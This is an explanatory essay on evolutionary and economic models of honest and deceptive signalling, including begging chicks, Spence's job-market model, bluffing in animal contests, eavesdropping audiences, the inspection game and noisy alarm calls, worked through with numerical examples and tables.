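Honest signallers have to gain more from signalling than liars do. If the signal cost every male 9, an acceptance rate that let low-quality males break even would also only let high-quality males break even, so high-quality males would have no particular reason to signal. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, distinguishes models in which signallers differ in their costs, like these peacocks, from those in which they differ in their benefits, like begging chicks. Either difference can sustain a hybrid equilibrium if lying costs too little for full honesty.

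Michael Spence's 1973 economic model of the job market is similar, with education as the signal. Workers know their own ability but employers do not. Education is harder for less able workers and makes no one more productive. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner 2013) analyses a version in which able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1. A course costs *e* to a less able worker and half as much to an able one. A less able worker who is mistaken for an able one earns 1 more, so education can separate the two groups perfectly only if *e* is at least 1.

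If *e* is below 1, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which all able workers and some of the less able take the course. In Wagner's simplified version, employers either take education at face value, paying graduates 2 and others 1, or ignore it and pay everyone the average. Suppose that half of workers are able and *e* is 0.8. In the hybrid equilibrium, half of the less able workers take the course, so two-thirds of graduates are able, and employers take education at face value 80% of the time. If the course became more expensive, employers would take education at face value more often, but the share of graduates who are able would stay the same, as with begging.

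That result depends on the simplification. In Spence's original model, employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A less able worker then breaks even when the extra pay for graduates equals *e*. If *e* is 0.8, graduates must earn 1.8, so 80% of them must be able. If *e* is 0.9, 90% must be. A more expensive signal reduces lying here because employers can adjust the wage to match the quality of graduates, whereas a parent with one indivisible meal can only change how often it gives. The rule that cost affects trust but not lying therefore applies to all-or-nothing responses, and it may fail when receivers can respond by degrees.

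Theorists knew that Spence's model had hybrid equilibria but often ignored them. The model has infinitely many equilibria, so economists devised criteria for discarding the less reasonable ones. One influential criterion leaves only the equilibrium in which able workers get just enough education to deter less able workers from copying them. Wagner thinks economists dismissed hybrids too hastily, since real employers treat a degree as an imperfect sign of ability.

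### Sharing a signal without randomising

A signal can also carry partial information without anyone acting at random. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, set hybrids aside as "degenerate" and studied partial pooling, in which signallers in neighbouring states always send the same signal. In their example, the beneficiary is equally likely to be desperate, needy or healthy, and its chance of surviving without the resource is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 respectively. Half of donors are needy and half are healthy, and their chance of surviving without the resource is 0.7 or 0.9 respectively.

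If the two are related by one half, this game has four equilibria of the kind they studied:

- All beneficiaries send the same free signal, and only healthy donors give.
- Each state has its own signal, with costs of, for example, 0, 0.1 and 0.25. Healthy donors give to desperate and needy beneficiaries, while needy donors give only to desperate ones. (Lachmann and Bergstrom set the highest cost at 0.2, but at this relatedness needy beneficiaries would then gain by sending the desperate signal.)
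- Desperate and needy beneficiaries share a signal that costs 0.1, and healthy donors give to those that send it. Needy donors never give.
- Needy and healthy beneficiaries share a free signal, while desperate ones pay 0.2 to stand apart. Healthy donors give to everyone, and needy donors give only to desperate beneficiaries.

In the missing combination, desperate and healthy beneficiaries share a signal while needy ones send another. Lachmann and Bergstrom proved that this arrangement cannot be stable. The worse a beneficiary's condition, the more it gains from a better chance of getting the resource, so if a healthy beneficiary would give something up for that chance, a needy one must be willing to as well. Signals can therefore group only neighbouring states. Lachmann and Bergstrom call such signals "essentially honest" because they never reverse the order of need.

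Everyone can benefit when beneficiaries in different states share a signal. Suppose a population contains only desperate and needy beneficiaries, each related to its donor by one half. The desperate need a signal with a cost of 0.125 to distinguish themselves, while the needy can use one with no cost. If a single healthy beneficiary arrives, giving each state its own signal would raise these costs to 0.15 and 0.025. If the newcomer instead sends the same signal as the needy, the costs don't rise, and donors lose almost nothing because they rarely meet it. Lachmann and Bergstrom describe the newcomer as posing as needy, although once donors allow for it, the signal means "needy or healthy".

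Partial pooling and the hybrid are hard to tell apart by how accurately receivers judge a signal. In both cases the receiver's estimate is right on average, and some signallers get food that the donor would have refused them if it had known their condition. The two differ in how signallers in the same state behave. With partial pooling, all healthy beneficiaries send the same signal, whereas at a hybrid some call and others don't. Variation in donors' responses is a less reliable clue. In Lachmann and Bergstrom's example, healthy donors answer signals that needy donors refuse, which could look random to an observer who didn't know the donors' condition.

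### When hunger and begging vary by degrees

Real chicks vary in how needy or healthy they are. Chisausky and colleagues argue that continuous models, in which states and signals vary by degrees, describe most biological systems better than models with two states and two signals. Kane and Zollman point out that every hybrid model up to 2015 had a fixed number of states, signals and responses, and that little was known about hybrids in continuous games.

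It is fairly simple to let only hunger vary by degrees. Suppose that what chicks gain from food ranges evenly from 0 to 1, while *k*, *d* and *c* stay at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Parents would like to feed only chicks that gain more than 0.8. In equilibrium, every chick that gains more than 0.6 calls, and parents answer one call in four. The average caller gains 0.8, so parents break even. A chick that gains exactly 0.6 also breaks even, because a one-in-four chance of a net gain of 0.4 is worth 0.1, the cost of the call. Half of all calls come from chicks that parents would refuse if they knew how much each chick would gain. The chicks now partially pool, since all those above 0.6 give the same call, and only the parents still act at random.

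Kane and Zollman did not know whether hybrid equilibria exist when chicks can also vary how loudly they call. They expected that a hybrid would probably require chicks at each level of hunger to choose among all possible calls with set probabilities, and parents to do something similar with their responses. Partial pooling does extend to continuous hunger, because Lachmann and Bergstrom's proof covers any division of states into neighbouring groups. They argue that earlier modellers missed partial pooling equilibria partly because those modellers used differential equations and assumed that signals change smoothly with the signaller's state, which rules out sudden jumps from one signal to another.

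Some natural interactions may be closer to the simple game than they look. Kane and Zollman note that important thresholds can divide a continuous variable into separate categories, and that some responses are all-or-nothing. A peahen, for example, may see tails of every length, but she either mates with a male or doesn't.

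## Can bluffing persist in animal fights?

A parent that answers a false begging call wastes a meal but does not hurt the chick, whereas the receiver in a contest over food, territory or a mate can attack the signaller. The conflict of interest is also sharper in a contest, because both animals want the same prize and are usually not close relatives. Noble recounts in *Tough guys don't dance* that early game theorists expected bluffing to destroy any signal of strength that a weak animal could fake.

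In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist described a game in which any animal can signal strength without effort, yet the signals are still honest. The risk of meeting a rival that really is strong deters animals from bluffing. Later models used the same risk to explain why some animals bluff and others don't.

### How the risk of attack keeps a free signal honest

Számadó (2017) describes Enquist's game in *When honesty and cheating pay off*. Chance makes each of two animals strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. Each then shows signal A or signal B. Showing either signal does not itself reduce an animal's fitness. Each animal then responds to the other's signal by fleeing, attacking, or attacking conditionally (waiting, and fighting only if the rival stays).

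The prize is worth *V*. A strong animal always beats a weak one, and equals win half of their fights against each other. Each animal loses *C*<sub>ww</sub> in a fight between two weak animals and *C*<sub>ss</sub> in a fight between two strong ones. In an unequal fight, the weak animal loses *C*<sub>ws</sub> and the strong one loses less, *C*<sub>sw</sub>. An animal also loses a small amount if it attacks a rival that is already fleeing (*F*<sub>A</sub>) or waits while a rival attacks (*F*<sub>P</sub>).

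In an honest population, strong animals show signal A and weak animals show signal B. A strong animal attacks a rival that shows A, but attacks one that shows B only if the rival stays. A weak animal flees from a rival that shows A and attacks one that shows B. Animals of equal strength therefore fight, while a weak animal gives way to a strong one without a fight.

A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A. It flees if its rival also shows A, and otherwise waits for the rival to leave. Suppose the prize is worth 24, two weak animals each lose 10 if they fight, and half of all animals are strong. An honest weak animal that meets another gets 12 − 10 = 2 on average. A bluffer that meets an honest weak animal gets all 24 because its rival flees, which is 22 more than it would get by being honest.

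But the bluffer is as likely to meet a strong rival, which takes it for an equal and attacks. An honest weak animal would have left unharmed. If the attack costs more than 22, bluffing lowers the animal's average payoff and honesty is stable. More generally, if *s* and *w* are the shares of strong and weak animals, bluffers cannot invade an honest population when

(*s*/*w*)*C*<sub>ws</sub> > *V*/2 + *C*<sub>ww</sub>.

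With equal numbers of strong and weak animals, this is Enquist's own condition as Noble reports it.

In an honest population, any rival that shows A is about to attack, so a strong animal that waited would lose *F*<sub>P</sub> for nothing. Attacking is therefore its best response to an equal. The same response harms any bluffer it meets, so strong animals don't need a separate motive to punish liars.

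The argument depends on bluffers being unable to escape. In Enquist's game, a weak animal that flees from a strong attacker loses as much as one that stands and fights. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, defends this assumption for quick contests over minor resources, such as a few seeds at a bird feeder, where a single peck can do more harm than the seeds are worth. The assumption is less plausible for rivals that display to each other from a distance. A bluffer with time to get away would lose little from an attack, and the signal would not stay honest.

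Peter Caryl argued in 1987 that Enquist's game, properly reconsidered, led to the opposite conclusion. Noble suspected that the game missed important details of real conflicts, in which animals can watch and respond to each other's movements throughout.

### A stable share of bluffers

In 2000 Számadó asked what happens in Enquist's game when the attack does too little harm to deter every bluffer. If *C*<sub>ws</sub> is 17 and the other values stay the same, the first bluffer gains 22 from weak rivals and loses 17 to strong ones, so bluffing spreads. As it does, bluffers meet fewer honest weak animals to scare off and more fellow bluffers.

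Let *p* be the share of weak animals that bluff. The payoffs to the two types of weak animal are as follows.

| Type | Meets a strong animal | Meets an honest weak animal | Meets a bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weak | 0 | *V*/2 − *C*<sub>ww</sub> = 2 | 0 |
| Bluffer | −*C*<sub>ws</sub> = −17 | *V* = 24 | *X* |

Two bluffers that meet both see A and both flee, and *X* is what each of them gets. The two types do equally well when

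*w*(1 − *p*)(*V*/2 − *C*<sub>ww</sub>) = −*sC*<sub>ws</sub> + *w*(1 − *p*)*V* + *wpX*.

The published versions of the game give different values for *X*. Számadó's comparison of the payoff tables shows that his 2000 paper and a 2009 paper with Szalai use *V*/2 − *C*<sub>ww</sub>, as if the two bluffers had fought. Helgesen and colleagues, who criticised both papers in 2013, use *V*/2, so that the bluffers split the prize without a fight. Hurd's 1997 payoff table also gives *V*/2.

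If they split the prize without a fight, solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − ((*s*/*w*)*C*<sub>ws</sub> − *V*/2) / *C*<sub>ww</sub> = 1 − (17 − 12)/10 = 50%.

If they also pay for a fight, bluffing is less rewarding and the share is smaller:

*p* = 1/2 + (*V*/2 − (*s*/*w*)*C*<sub>ws</sub>) / (2*C*<sub>ww</sub>) = 1/2 + (12 − 17)/20 = 25%.

Suppose 50 of 100 animals are strong, and all 50 show A, the signal of strength. If half of the 50 weak animals bluff by showing A too, a third of all A signals are false. If a quarter bluff, a fifth are false. As in the begging game, some weak animals could always bluff while the others never do, or each weak animal could bluff with probability *p*.

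Bluffing becomes rarer as strong animals become more common. With these values, no weak animal gains by bluffing once more than 56% of the population is strong. If bluffers split the prize, all weak animals do better by bluffing when less than 41% of the population is strong, so honest and bluffing weak animals coexist only in the fairly narrow range between 41% and 56%. If bluffers also lose fitness by fighting, the lower limit falls to about 11%.

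These calculations show what share of bluffers would leave the two weak types equally well off, but not whether some other behaviour would do better than both. In the 50% mixture, a weak animal that shows A and then attacks rivals that show A would do better. Against a strong rival it loses 17, as it would if it fled. Against an ordinary bluffer, which flees, it gets nearly all of the 24 instead of 12. If *F*<sub>A</sub> is small, its average payoff is almost 3.5, compared with 0.5 for both original types, so this behaviour spreads.

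Strong animals may also have reason to change strategy. Once a third of the animals that show A are bluffers that will flee anyway, a strong animal does better to wait than to attack if *F*<sub>A</sub> is more than twice *F*<sub>P</sub>. If strong animals waited, bluffers could leave without suffering the harm that otherwise limits bluffing.

The 25% mixture has the same weakness if its bluffers flee, but it works if they fight. Two bluffers that attack each other get *V*/2 − *C*<sub>ww</sub> each, so the share that bluffs is still 25%. A bluffer that fled instead would bear the cost of the fight without a chance of winning. Strong animals have no reason to wait, because every rival that shows A is ready to attack. If a fight between strong animals also has a cost of 10, no animal can do better by switching to another combination of signal and response. A stable mixture of honest and bluffing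 weak animals is therefore possible in Enquist's game, provided the bluffers fight rather than flee.

### Strong animals that signal weakness

Szalai and Számadó (2009) looked for mixtures of more types. They simulated populations with eight possible strategies, including strong animals that signal weakness and animals that always attack or always flee, under more than 10,000 combinations of parameter values. Strength was inherited, so the shares of strong and weak animals could evolve. Fights between two strong animals caused the most harm, so strength was not always an advantage. An animal that fled from an attack could avoid some of the harm, which favoured bluffers that flee.

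Számadó lists six main outcomes in which animals used signals:

- honest strong and honest weak animals;
- honest strong animals and strong animals that signal weakness;
- honest strong animals, honest weak animals and weak bluffers;
- honest strong animals, strong animals that signal weakness and weak bluffers;
- all four of these types together;
- honest strong animals, honest weak animals, weak bluffers and cowards.

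Hurd considered a strong animal that signals weakness and then attacks. He called this strategy the Trojan sparrow. It cannot invade an honest population, because the animal has to fight weak rivals that would have fled if it had signalled strength. A strong animal can benefit from signalling weakness, however, if it also backs down.

Suppose every animal is strong, the prize is worth 24 and a fight costs each side 20. Some animals show A and attack others that show A. The rest show B, flee from A and fight others that show B. When two animals that show A meet, each loses 8 on average, whereas one that shows B gets away with nothing lost. But an animal that shows A takes the whole prize from one that shows B. The two types do equally well when

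1/2 + *V*/(4*C*<sub>ss</sub>) = 1/2 + 24/80 = 80%

of the population shows A. Anyone who took B to mean "weak" would be wrong every time, but it is a reliable sign that the animal will give way to a threat. Whether B counts as deceptive depends on whether receivers take it to be about strength or about intentions. Since they only need to predict whether a rival will fight, describing these animals as liars is misleading.

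In mixtures that also contain weak animals, signals A and B can each come from a weak or a strong animal. Számadó suggests that frequency dependence could explain why some song sparrows threaten more than their aggressiveness warrants and others less. In later work, he allowed all the strategies in the game and kept Szalai and Számadó's other assumptions. Mixtures with bluffers still appeared, although simulations give different results for how easily they evolve. When two fleeing animals split the prize without suffering the losses of a fight, the mixture of all four types was replaced by one with a different kind of weak bluffer, which, judging by how he numbers the strategies, signals and fights just as an honest strong animal does.

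### Why the weakest animals may threaten most

Signals have no cost in any of these mixtures. Hurd also asked what would happen in Enquist's game if one of the signals had a cost. He found that a signal of weakness can be costly but a signal of strength must have a low cost, which is the opposite of what the handicap principle predicts.

Suppose the prize is worth 24, each side loses 4 in a fight between equals, and in an unequal fight the strong animal loses 2 and the weak one 40. If signalling strength reduced its payoff by more than 1, a strong animal would do better to signal weakness and fight whoever stayed. But a weak animal would give up as much as 4 to signal weakness and still gain from the contest on average. Strong animals gain less from avoiding a fight, because they could win many of the fights they avoid, so they are willing to give up less for a signal that prevents one.

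Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons made a related argument for bluffing in 1995 to explain why mantis shrimps threaten most often just after moulting, when they are too soft to fight. Their article *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes a model in which a resident either threatens or stays quiet and an intruder either attacks or flees. Strength varies by degrees, neither animal knows the other's strength, and the stronger always wins a fight.

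Fighting harms both animals, and harms weaker animals more. A threat does the resident no harm if the intruder leaves, but exposes it to extra injury if a stronger intruder attacks. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons found that there is always an evolutionarily stable strategy in which the weakest and the strongest residents threaten and those in between do not.

Suppose, for example, that strength is evenly distributed and a cavity is worth 10. A fight reduces the strongest animal's payoff by 4, rising steadily to 8 for the weakest, and a resident that threatens loses a further 5 if a stronger intruder attacks. At equilibrium, about the weakest 10% of residents and the strongest 8% threaten. The weakest 57% of intruders leave if the resident is quiet, and the weakest 66% leave if it threatens, so a threat deters an additional 9% of all intruders.

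| Resident | Value of deterring one such intruder | Chance that a stronger intruder attacks anyway | Average effect of threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 18.0 | 34% | +0.04 |
| Stronger than 66% of intruders | 5.4 | 34% | −1.18 |
| Strongest | 4.0 | 0% | +0.38 |

The weakest resident would lose both the cavity and the fight, so deterring an intruder is worth 10 + 8 to it. The resident in the middle row would beat the same intruder, so a threat only spares it the fight, which is too small a benefit to make up for the risk that one of the strongest intruders attacks. The strongest resident gains even less from a threat, but it has no stronger rival to fear.

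The weakest animals barely gain from bluffing because intruders adjust to them. If more weak residents threatened, intruders would be more likely to win easily, so more of them would attack, and bluffing would harm the bluffers more than it helped them. This is negative frequency dependence again, but here it sets how weak a resident has to be before it bluffs, without requiring any animal to act at random.

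In this example, just over half of all threats are bluffs, yet many intruders do better to leave. The weakest intruder that attacks would beat all the bluffers and lose to all the strong residents that threaten. It would win 54% of the time, for an average gain of 5.4, which equals its loss from fighting. Any weaker intruder does better to leave. In a University of Rochester news release, Adams compared the threats to draw poker, in which a player with a weak hand sometimes does best to raise the stakes.

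Lachmann and Bergstrom's result that signals can group only neighbouring states does not extend to this model. In their game, the value of the resource rose steadily with need, but here the value of a threat does not rise or fall steadily with strength. The weakest and strongest animals can therefore share a signal that those in the middle avoid. An intruder that hears a threat learns that the resident is probably very weak or very strong, but not which.

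In Számadó's mixture, all weak animals are equally weak, so differences in condition can't explain why some bluff and others don't. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons instead predict that the weakest animals will bluff. Biologists who could measure strength could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether bluffing is concentrated among the weakest animals.

### When every animal exaggerates

Animals can also exaggerate by degrees, for example by raising their fur to look larger. Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, compared such signals with weapons such as antlers, which both intimidate rivals and help in a fight. They count a weapon as an honest signal because it makes its owner a better fighter.

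In their model, two males compete for a mate in up to three stages: a display from a distance, low-intensity physical contact and a full fight. The contest moves to the next stage only if both males want it to. During the display, each male judges his rival's fighting ability as (1 + *S*)*B*, where *B* is the rival's body size and *S* is the size of his signal. This is the rival's actual ability if his signal is honest, but if it is dishonest, his actual ability is just *B*. Physical contact gives both males information about actual ability, so a dishonest signal is useful only during the display.

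In the model, contests over mates made both honest and dishonest signals evolve to be larger than they otherwise would, but all else being equal, honest signals were always larger than dishonest ones. An honest signal helps a male at every stage of a contest, whereas a dishonest one helps him only if his rival backs down early. Both kinds were equally demanding to produce, so males invested more in honest signals.

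The size of dishonest signals depends on how many contests end at the display. When losing a fight does little harm, males that make contact always go on to fight. If losing does somewhat more harm, fewer males risk contact, more contests end at the display, and dishonest signals grow. If losing does even more harm, males that have made contact become willing to back down. Contact is then safer, so more males try it and dishonest signals shrink. Dashtbali and colleagues suggest that biologists could test whether dishonest signals are largest where most contests end at the display.

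Exaggeration in this model brings males little advantage over each other, but each has to exaggerate because the others do. Suppose two males have body sizes of 1.5 and 1.2, and a dishonest signal of size 1 makes each look twice as strong. They appear to have abilities of 3 and 2.4, so the larger male still looks 25% stronger. If he gave up his signal while his rival kept one, he would look weaker, at 1.5 against 2.4.

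Rivals would judge better if they could discount the exaggeration, but in the model they cannot see body size separately from the signal. If they ignored the signal, they would also lose real information about size. This protects dishonest signals, but bluffers in Enquist's game lack this protection because a receiver there can stop responding to A.

Dashtbali and colleagues treat a signal as either honest or dishonest from the start, so their model does not show honest and dishonest signallers coexisting in one population. Every male in the model uses the same kind of signal, with only small random differences in size. They also point out that dishonest signals may often take fewer resources to produce than weapons. If so, males that could invest in either might put more into dishonest signals than the model predicts.

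## Can several audiences, or the cost of checking, keep deception alive?

The models so far pair one signaller with one receiver, which hears the signal perfectly and rarely has a chance to test it before responding. Many real signals reach several receivers at once. Receivers can also often learn more by spending time or taking a risk, and they sometimes mishear. These conditions give deception further ways to persist.

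### One call, two kinds of listener

A male green frog's mating call attracts females, but it also attracts sneaky males, which hold no territory and try to intercept the females on their way to him. Usually the caller courts the frogs that approach, but sometimes he attacks them. Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, offer an explanation for this kind of inconsistency. In their model, several types of listener hear the same signal and have different payoffs, so a signaller may benefit from being honest only part of the time.

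The New York Times (2006) described the basic version, in which one signaller is either honest or deceptive and two listeners each treat the signal as either true or false. All three shift towards whatever currently benefits them more, which could represent learning within a lifetime or evolution over generations. Rowell and colleagues found that honesty and deception could coexist stably while listeners went on believing the signal.

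In a hypothetical example, each call reaches one female and one sneaky male. The call advertises courtship, so it is deceptive if the caller then attacks. As long as females approach, the caller's payoffs depend on what the sneaky male does.

| | Sneaky male approaches | Sneaky male stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Caller courts | 2 | 10 |
| Caller attacks | 6 | 4 |

Attacking and courting work equally well for callers when sneaky males approach 60% of the time. Callers do better to attack if sneaky males approach more often than that, and to court if they approach less often.

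Suppose a sneaky male gains 3 by approaching a caller that courts and loses 9 by approaching one that attacks. He breaks even when a quarter of calls are deceptive. A female gains 6 if the caller courts her and loses 4 if he attacks, so she does better by approaching as long as fewer than 60% of calls are deceptive. At equilibrium, a quarter of calls are deceptive, sneaky males respond to 60% of calls, and females respond to all of them.

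For this mixture to be possible, callers must gain by attacking when both females and sneaky males approach, but lose by attacking when only females do. Sneaky males must also give up on the call at a lower rate of deception than females do. If attacks harmed females so much that females broke even at a 20% rate of deception, they would start to leave before any sneaky male did.

Deception here depends on both audiences. Without sneaky males, a caller would always do better to court, and without females he would have no reason to call. Females gain an average of 3.5 by approaching, but sneaky males, like parents at the hybrid equilibrium, gain nothing on average by responding to calls. The sneaky males' payoffs determine how common deception is. If they lost 27 instead of 9 from an attack, only a tenth of calls would be deceptive.

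Callers would do better still if all of them attacked slightly more than a quarter of the time. Every sneaky male would then stay away while the females kept coming, and callers would average about 8.5 instead of 5.2. But once the sneaky males had gone, each caller would do better to court every time, so deception would become rarer and the sneaky males would return.

Rowell and his colleagues also apply the theory to animals that bluff rivals for mates or territories. Some small green frogs deepen their calls to sound bigger, and rivals that could beat them keep away because the caller might really be large. The same risk protects bluffers in Enquist's game. Rowell has also considered terrorist groups whose online messages reach both their sleeper cells and the government. False messages can lead the government to waste resources preparing for attacks that never come.

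A signaller that could address each listener separately would not need this compromise. Some male cuttlefish come close by showing a different display on each side of the body, but most calls and colours reach everyone nearby. Reeve told The New York Times that the model still needed detailed experimental tests. The newspaper also reported a suggestion that solitary animals may have evolved to be more honest than those in large societies. Counting listeners would not test this well, because the argument requires listeners that gain and lose by different amounts. Searcy and Nowicki point out that eavesdroppers can also impose extra costs on a signaller, so an audience could make some signals more reliable.

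### Why receivers settle for less reliable signals

Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, argued that theorists had counted the cost of making a signal but neglected the cost of assessing one. Red deer stags compete by roaring, and weak stags apparently cannot roar at a high rate. But a stag defending a group of females starts slowly and reaches his full rate only if a challenger roars back just as hard, so the challenger may have to exhaust himself to learn how strong his rival is.

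Females also spend time or take risks to assess males. Female sage grouse prefer males that attend the display ground regularly, so they have to visit often enough to notice. A female frog that stays close to a calling male shares the risk that his calls will attract a predator. In many displays, the length or variety that makes the signal hard to fake also makes it slow to assess. Antlers are an exception, since they are a burden to grow but take only a glance to assess.

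A receiver should check a signal only if it is likely to learn something new and useful. Hens fight when they first meet, then remember who won and stop challenging the birds that beat them. Stags cannot rely on memory in this way, because a stag defending females has little time to eat and may lose weight throughout the mating season. Last week's contest may be a poor guide to his strength today, so another roaring match can be worth the effort.

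Animals that often meet strangers cannot remember every individual, but they can learn about categories. A bird that has lost several fights to rivals with the same plumage may learn to avoid every bird that has it. The plumage then works as a conventional signal, and a weak bird that grows it can win without fighting. Predators also learn to avoid warning colours without tasting each insect, so edible mimics can survive.

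According to Dawkins and Guilford, occasional checks, which they call probing, stop these cheats from taking over. For example, a bird might challenge a rival whose plumage suggests that it is strong. The more cheats there are, the more likely the challenger is to expose one, but when cheats are rare, the challenger will probably end up fighting a strong bird. Honest signallers therefore protect the cheats by making probing dangerous.

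### How often should receivers check?

Dawkins and Guilford made their case in words, but a standard model from game theory, the inspection game, can illustrate it. A receiver either trusts a signal or checks it at a cost *g*, and a check always exposes a lie. If the receiver trusts a lie, it loses *L*. When a share *x* of signals are lies, trusting costs an average of *xL*, so receivers break even when

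*x* = *g*/*L*.

A liar gains *G* if the receiver trusts it and loses *F* if the receiver checks. If receivers check a share *c* of signals, a lie breaks even when (1 − *c*)*G* = *cF*, or

*c* = *G*/(*G* + *F*).

With invented values of *g* = 1, *L* = 20, *G* = 4 and *F* = 12, 5% of signals are lies and receivers check 25% of them. If lies rose to 10%, receivers would lose 2 on average by trusting a signal and only 1 by checking it, so they would check more often and lying would stop being worthwhile. If lies fell below 5%, receivers would check less and lying would become profitable again.

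| Change | Signals that are lies | Signals that receivers check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| Liars lose three times as much when caught (*F* = 36) | 5% | 10% |
| Checking costs half as much (*g* = 0.5) | 2.5% | 25% |
| The prize is worth twice as much (*L* = 40, *G* = 8) | 2.5% | 40% |

In the inspection game, a harsher penalty reduces checking but not lying. Receivers check only to avoid being deceived, and the penalty does not change how much they lose by trusting a lie. With a harsher penalty, however, fewer checks are enough to deter additional liars. Receivers are no better off, since they still lose an average of 1 per signal, but honest signallers may benefit because fewer receivers challenge them. At the hybrid equilibrium in begging, trust can similarly change without a change in lying.

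The result depends on receivers being free to check less. If they always checked a quarter of signals, any penalty above 12 would end lying. Punishment can matter more in other models. In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, whether a population reaches a mixture of honesty and deception depends on the level of punishment.

The last row of the table bears on Rohwer's 1975 report, which Dawkins and Guilford cite, that birds were more likely to respect plumage badges when food was scattered than when it was concentrated in one place. Dawkins and Guilford suggest that scattered food is not worth the cost of uncovering a cheat. In the inspection game, a more valuable prize also leads to more checks, and it leads to fewer lies as well. But a bird cannot change its plumage between meals, so the share of false badges cannot fall as soon as the prize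 grows. If 5% of badges are false and the prize suddenly doubles in value, trusting costs 2 on average and checking still costs 1, so receivers do best to check every badge.

Checks can also fail. If a check exposes a lie only half the time, receivers break even on checking when 10% of signals are lies, and they have to check half of all signals to hold lying at that level. In this example, both rates are twice what they would be with reliable checks.

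Dawkins and Guilford concluded that costly, fully honest signals should be rare and deception widespread. Searcy and Nowicki are not convinced that conventional signals are especially prone to lying. They point out that models can produce both honesty and deceit, whether the signal itself is costly to make or only receivers' reactions are costly. The inspection game supports their caution, because it allows very few lies when a check costs little compared with the loss from being deceived. Dawkins and Guilford give good reasons to expect some cheating in conventional signals, but the amount depends on costs that biologists would have to measure for each species.

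### Mistakes and lies

Searcy and Nowicki count a false signal as deceptive only if the signaller benefits from the response, and otherwise call it an error. Shrikes, for instance, warn each other of predators but sometimes give false alarms that scare other shrikes away from food. The false alarm is deceptive if the caller then takes the abandoned food, but an error if the caller mistook a pigeon for a hawk and fled too.

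This test can misclassify a single call, because a shrike that calls by mistake might still get the food. Over many calls, mistakes and deception should produce different patterns. If shrikes give more false alarms when another bird has found food, mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the increase unless poor visibility or a similar cause made them more common.

Receivers also make mistakes, but these do not necessarily lead to lying. In 1992 Johnstone and Grafen added perceptual error to a model of the handicap principle, because earlier versions had assumed that receivers perceived every signal exactly. They found that signalling still had to be honest at equilibrium for many types of error. A female might misjudge a male because the wind distorted his call, even though he had not exaggerated.

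Perceptual error may nevertheless make signals fall into separate levels instead of varying smoothly, according to tentative numerical results that Grafen and Johnstone reported in *Why we need ESS signalling theory*. This is probably because a slightly stronger display brings no benefit if receivers cannot notice the difference. Signallers of somewhat different quality would then share a level, as in partial pooling.

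The biologist Haven Wiley gave noise a larger role. His *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?* presents both honesty and deception as stable features of noisy communication. His argument, which Searcy and Nowicki summarise, uses signal detection theory, the study of how to make decisions when wanted and unwanted signals overlap. A receiver has to set a threshold for how convincing a signal must be before responding to it. Lowering the threshold leads to more false alarms and raising it leads to more missed genuine signals, so no threshold minimises both kinds of error.

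If missing a genuine signal is much worse than responding to a false one, a receiver does best with a low threshold for responding. Wiley calls the result "adaptive gullibility". Suppose a small bird hears both real alarm calls and imitations that other animals use to scare it off its food. Real calls sound more convincing on average, but noise makes the two overlap. In the following illustration, each type's convincingness follows a bell curve, with the averages two standard deviations apart. Ignoring a real alarm is 20 times as bad as fleeing for nothing.

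| Imitations per real alarm | Real alarms that the bird heeds | Imitations that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 69% |
| 5 | 95% | 38% |
| 20 | 84% | 16% |

The bird does best to flee from most imitations when they are no more common than real alarms. As imitations become more common, it should raise its threshold for fleeing, which makes each one less likely to work. If an imitator loses 38% as much by making an imitation as it gains from a successful one, it breaks even at five imitations per real alarm. The bird is still better off with this threshold than ignoring all alarms. Negative frequency dependence can therefore limit lying even when receivers neither test signals nor respond at random.

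In the earlier models, a receiver cannot distinguish an honest signal from a deceptive one. Wiley's approach applies when the two differ on average but overlap. Searcy and Nowicki think that many deceptive signals in nature are identical to honest ones, which would leave receivers no threshold to adjust. They add that context might still help. For example, a shrike could be more sceptical of alarms it hears while holding food, even if false alarms sound exactly like real ones.

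Noise can also make an honest signal take a lot of energy for reasons unrelated to lying. If mistaking noise for a call harms receivers, they do better by responding only to loud calls, so signallers have to call loudly to get a response. A biologist who finds that a call takes a lot of energy therefore cannot assume that the energy keeps it honest.

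## Must signals be honest on average?

Grafen argued that signals need only be honest "on average" to last, and Hurd reports that biologists widely accept the idea. The phrase can mean that most signals are true. It can also mean that signals are informative, so that, for example, an animal that calls is more likely to be hungry than one that doesn't. Or it can mean that receivers do better by responding to a signal than by ignoring it.

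Signals can be mostly true without being informative. If 90 of 100 chicks are hungry and all 100 call, 90% of calls are true. But a parent learns nothing from the calls and could do just as well by feeding every chick without listening.

In the hybrid equilibrium in begging, most calls can also be false. Suppose that only 10% of chicks are needy. Food is worth 0.9 to a needy chick and 0.3 to a healthy one, and giving it away lowers the parent's payoff by 0.2. As before, relatedness is 0.5 and calling lowers a chick's payoff by 0.1. The formulas given earlier then imply that one call in six is true and that parents answer half of all calls. Out of 100 chicks, all ten needy ones call, and so do 50 of the 90 healthy ones.

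Five calls in six are false, but a call still raises the chance that a chick is needy from 10% to about 17%, and silence lowers it to zero. A parent gains 0.25 by feeding a needy caller and loses 0.05 by feeding a healthy one, so the gain from one true call exactly offsets the losses from five false ones. The calls are informative even though most are false and parents gain nothing on average by feeding callers.

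Signals that are mostly false can also be worth heeding. In the earlier example of noisy alarm calls, ignoring a real alarm is 20 times as bad as fleeing for nothing. If only one alarm in five is real, a bird loses five times as much on average by staying as by fleeing.

| | Mostly true? | Informative? | Worth heeding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chick calls, and 90% are hungry | Yes (90%) | No | No |
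| Hybrid equilibrium with rare need | No (17%) | Yes (10% rises to 17%) | No (parents break even) |
| Alarm calls, one in five real | No (20%) | Yes, if hawks are otherwise rarer | Yes |
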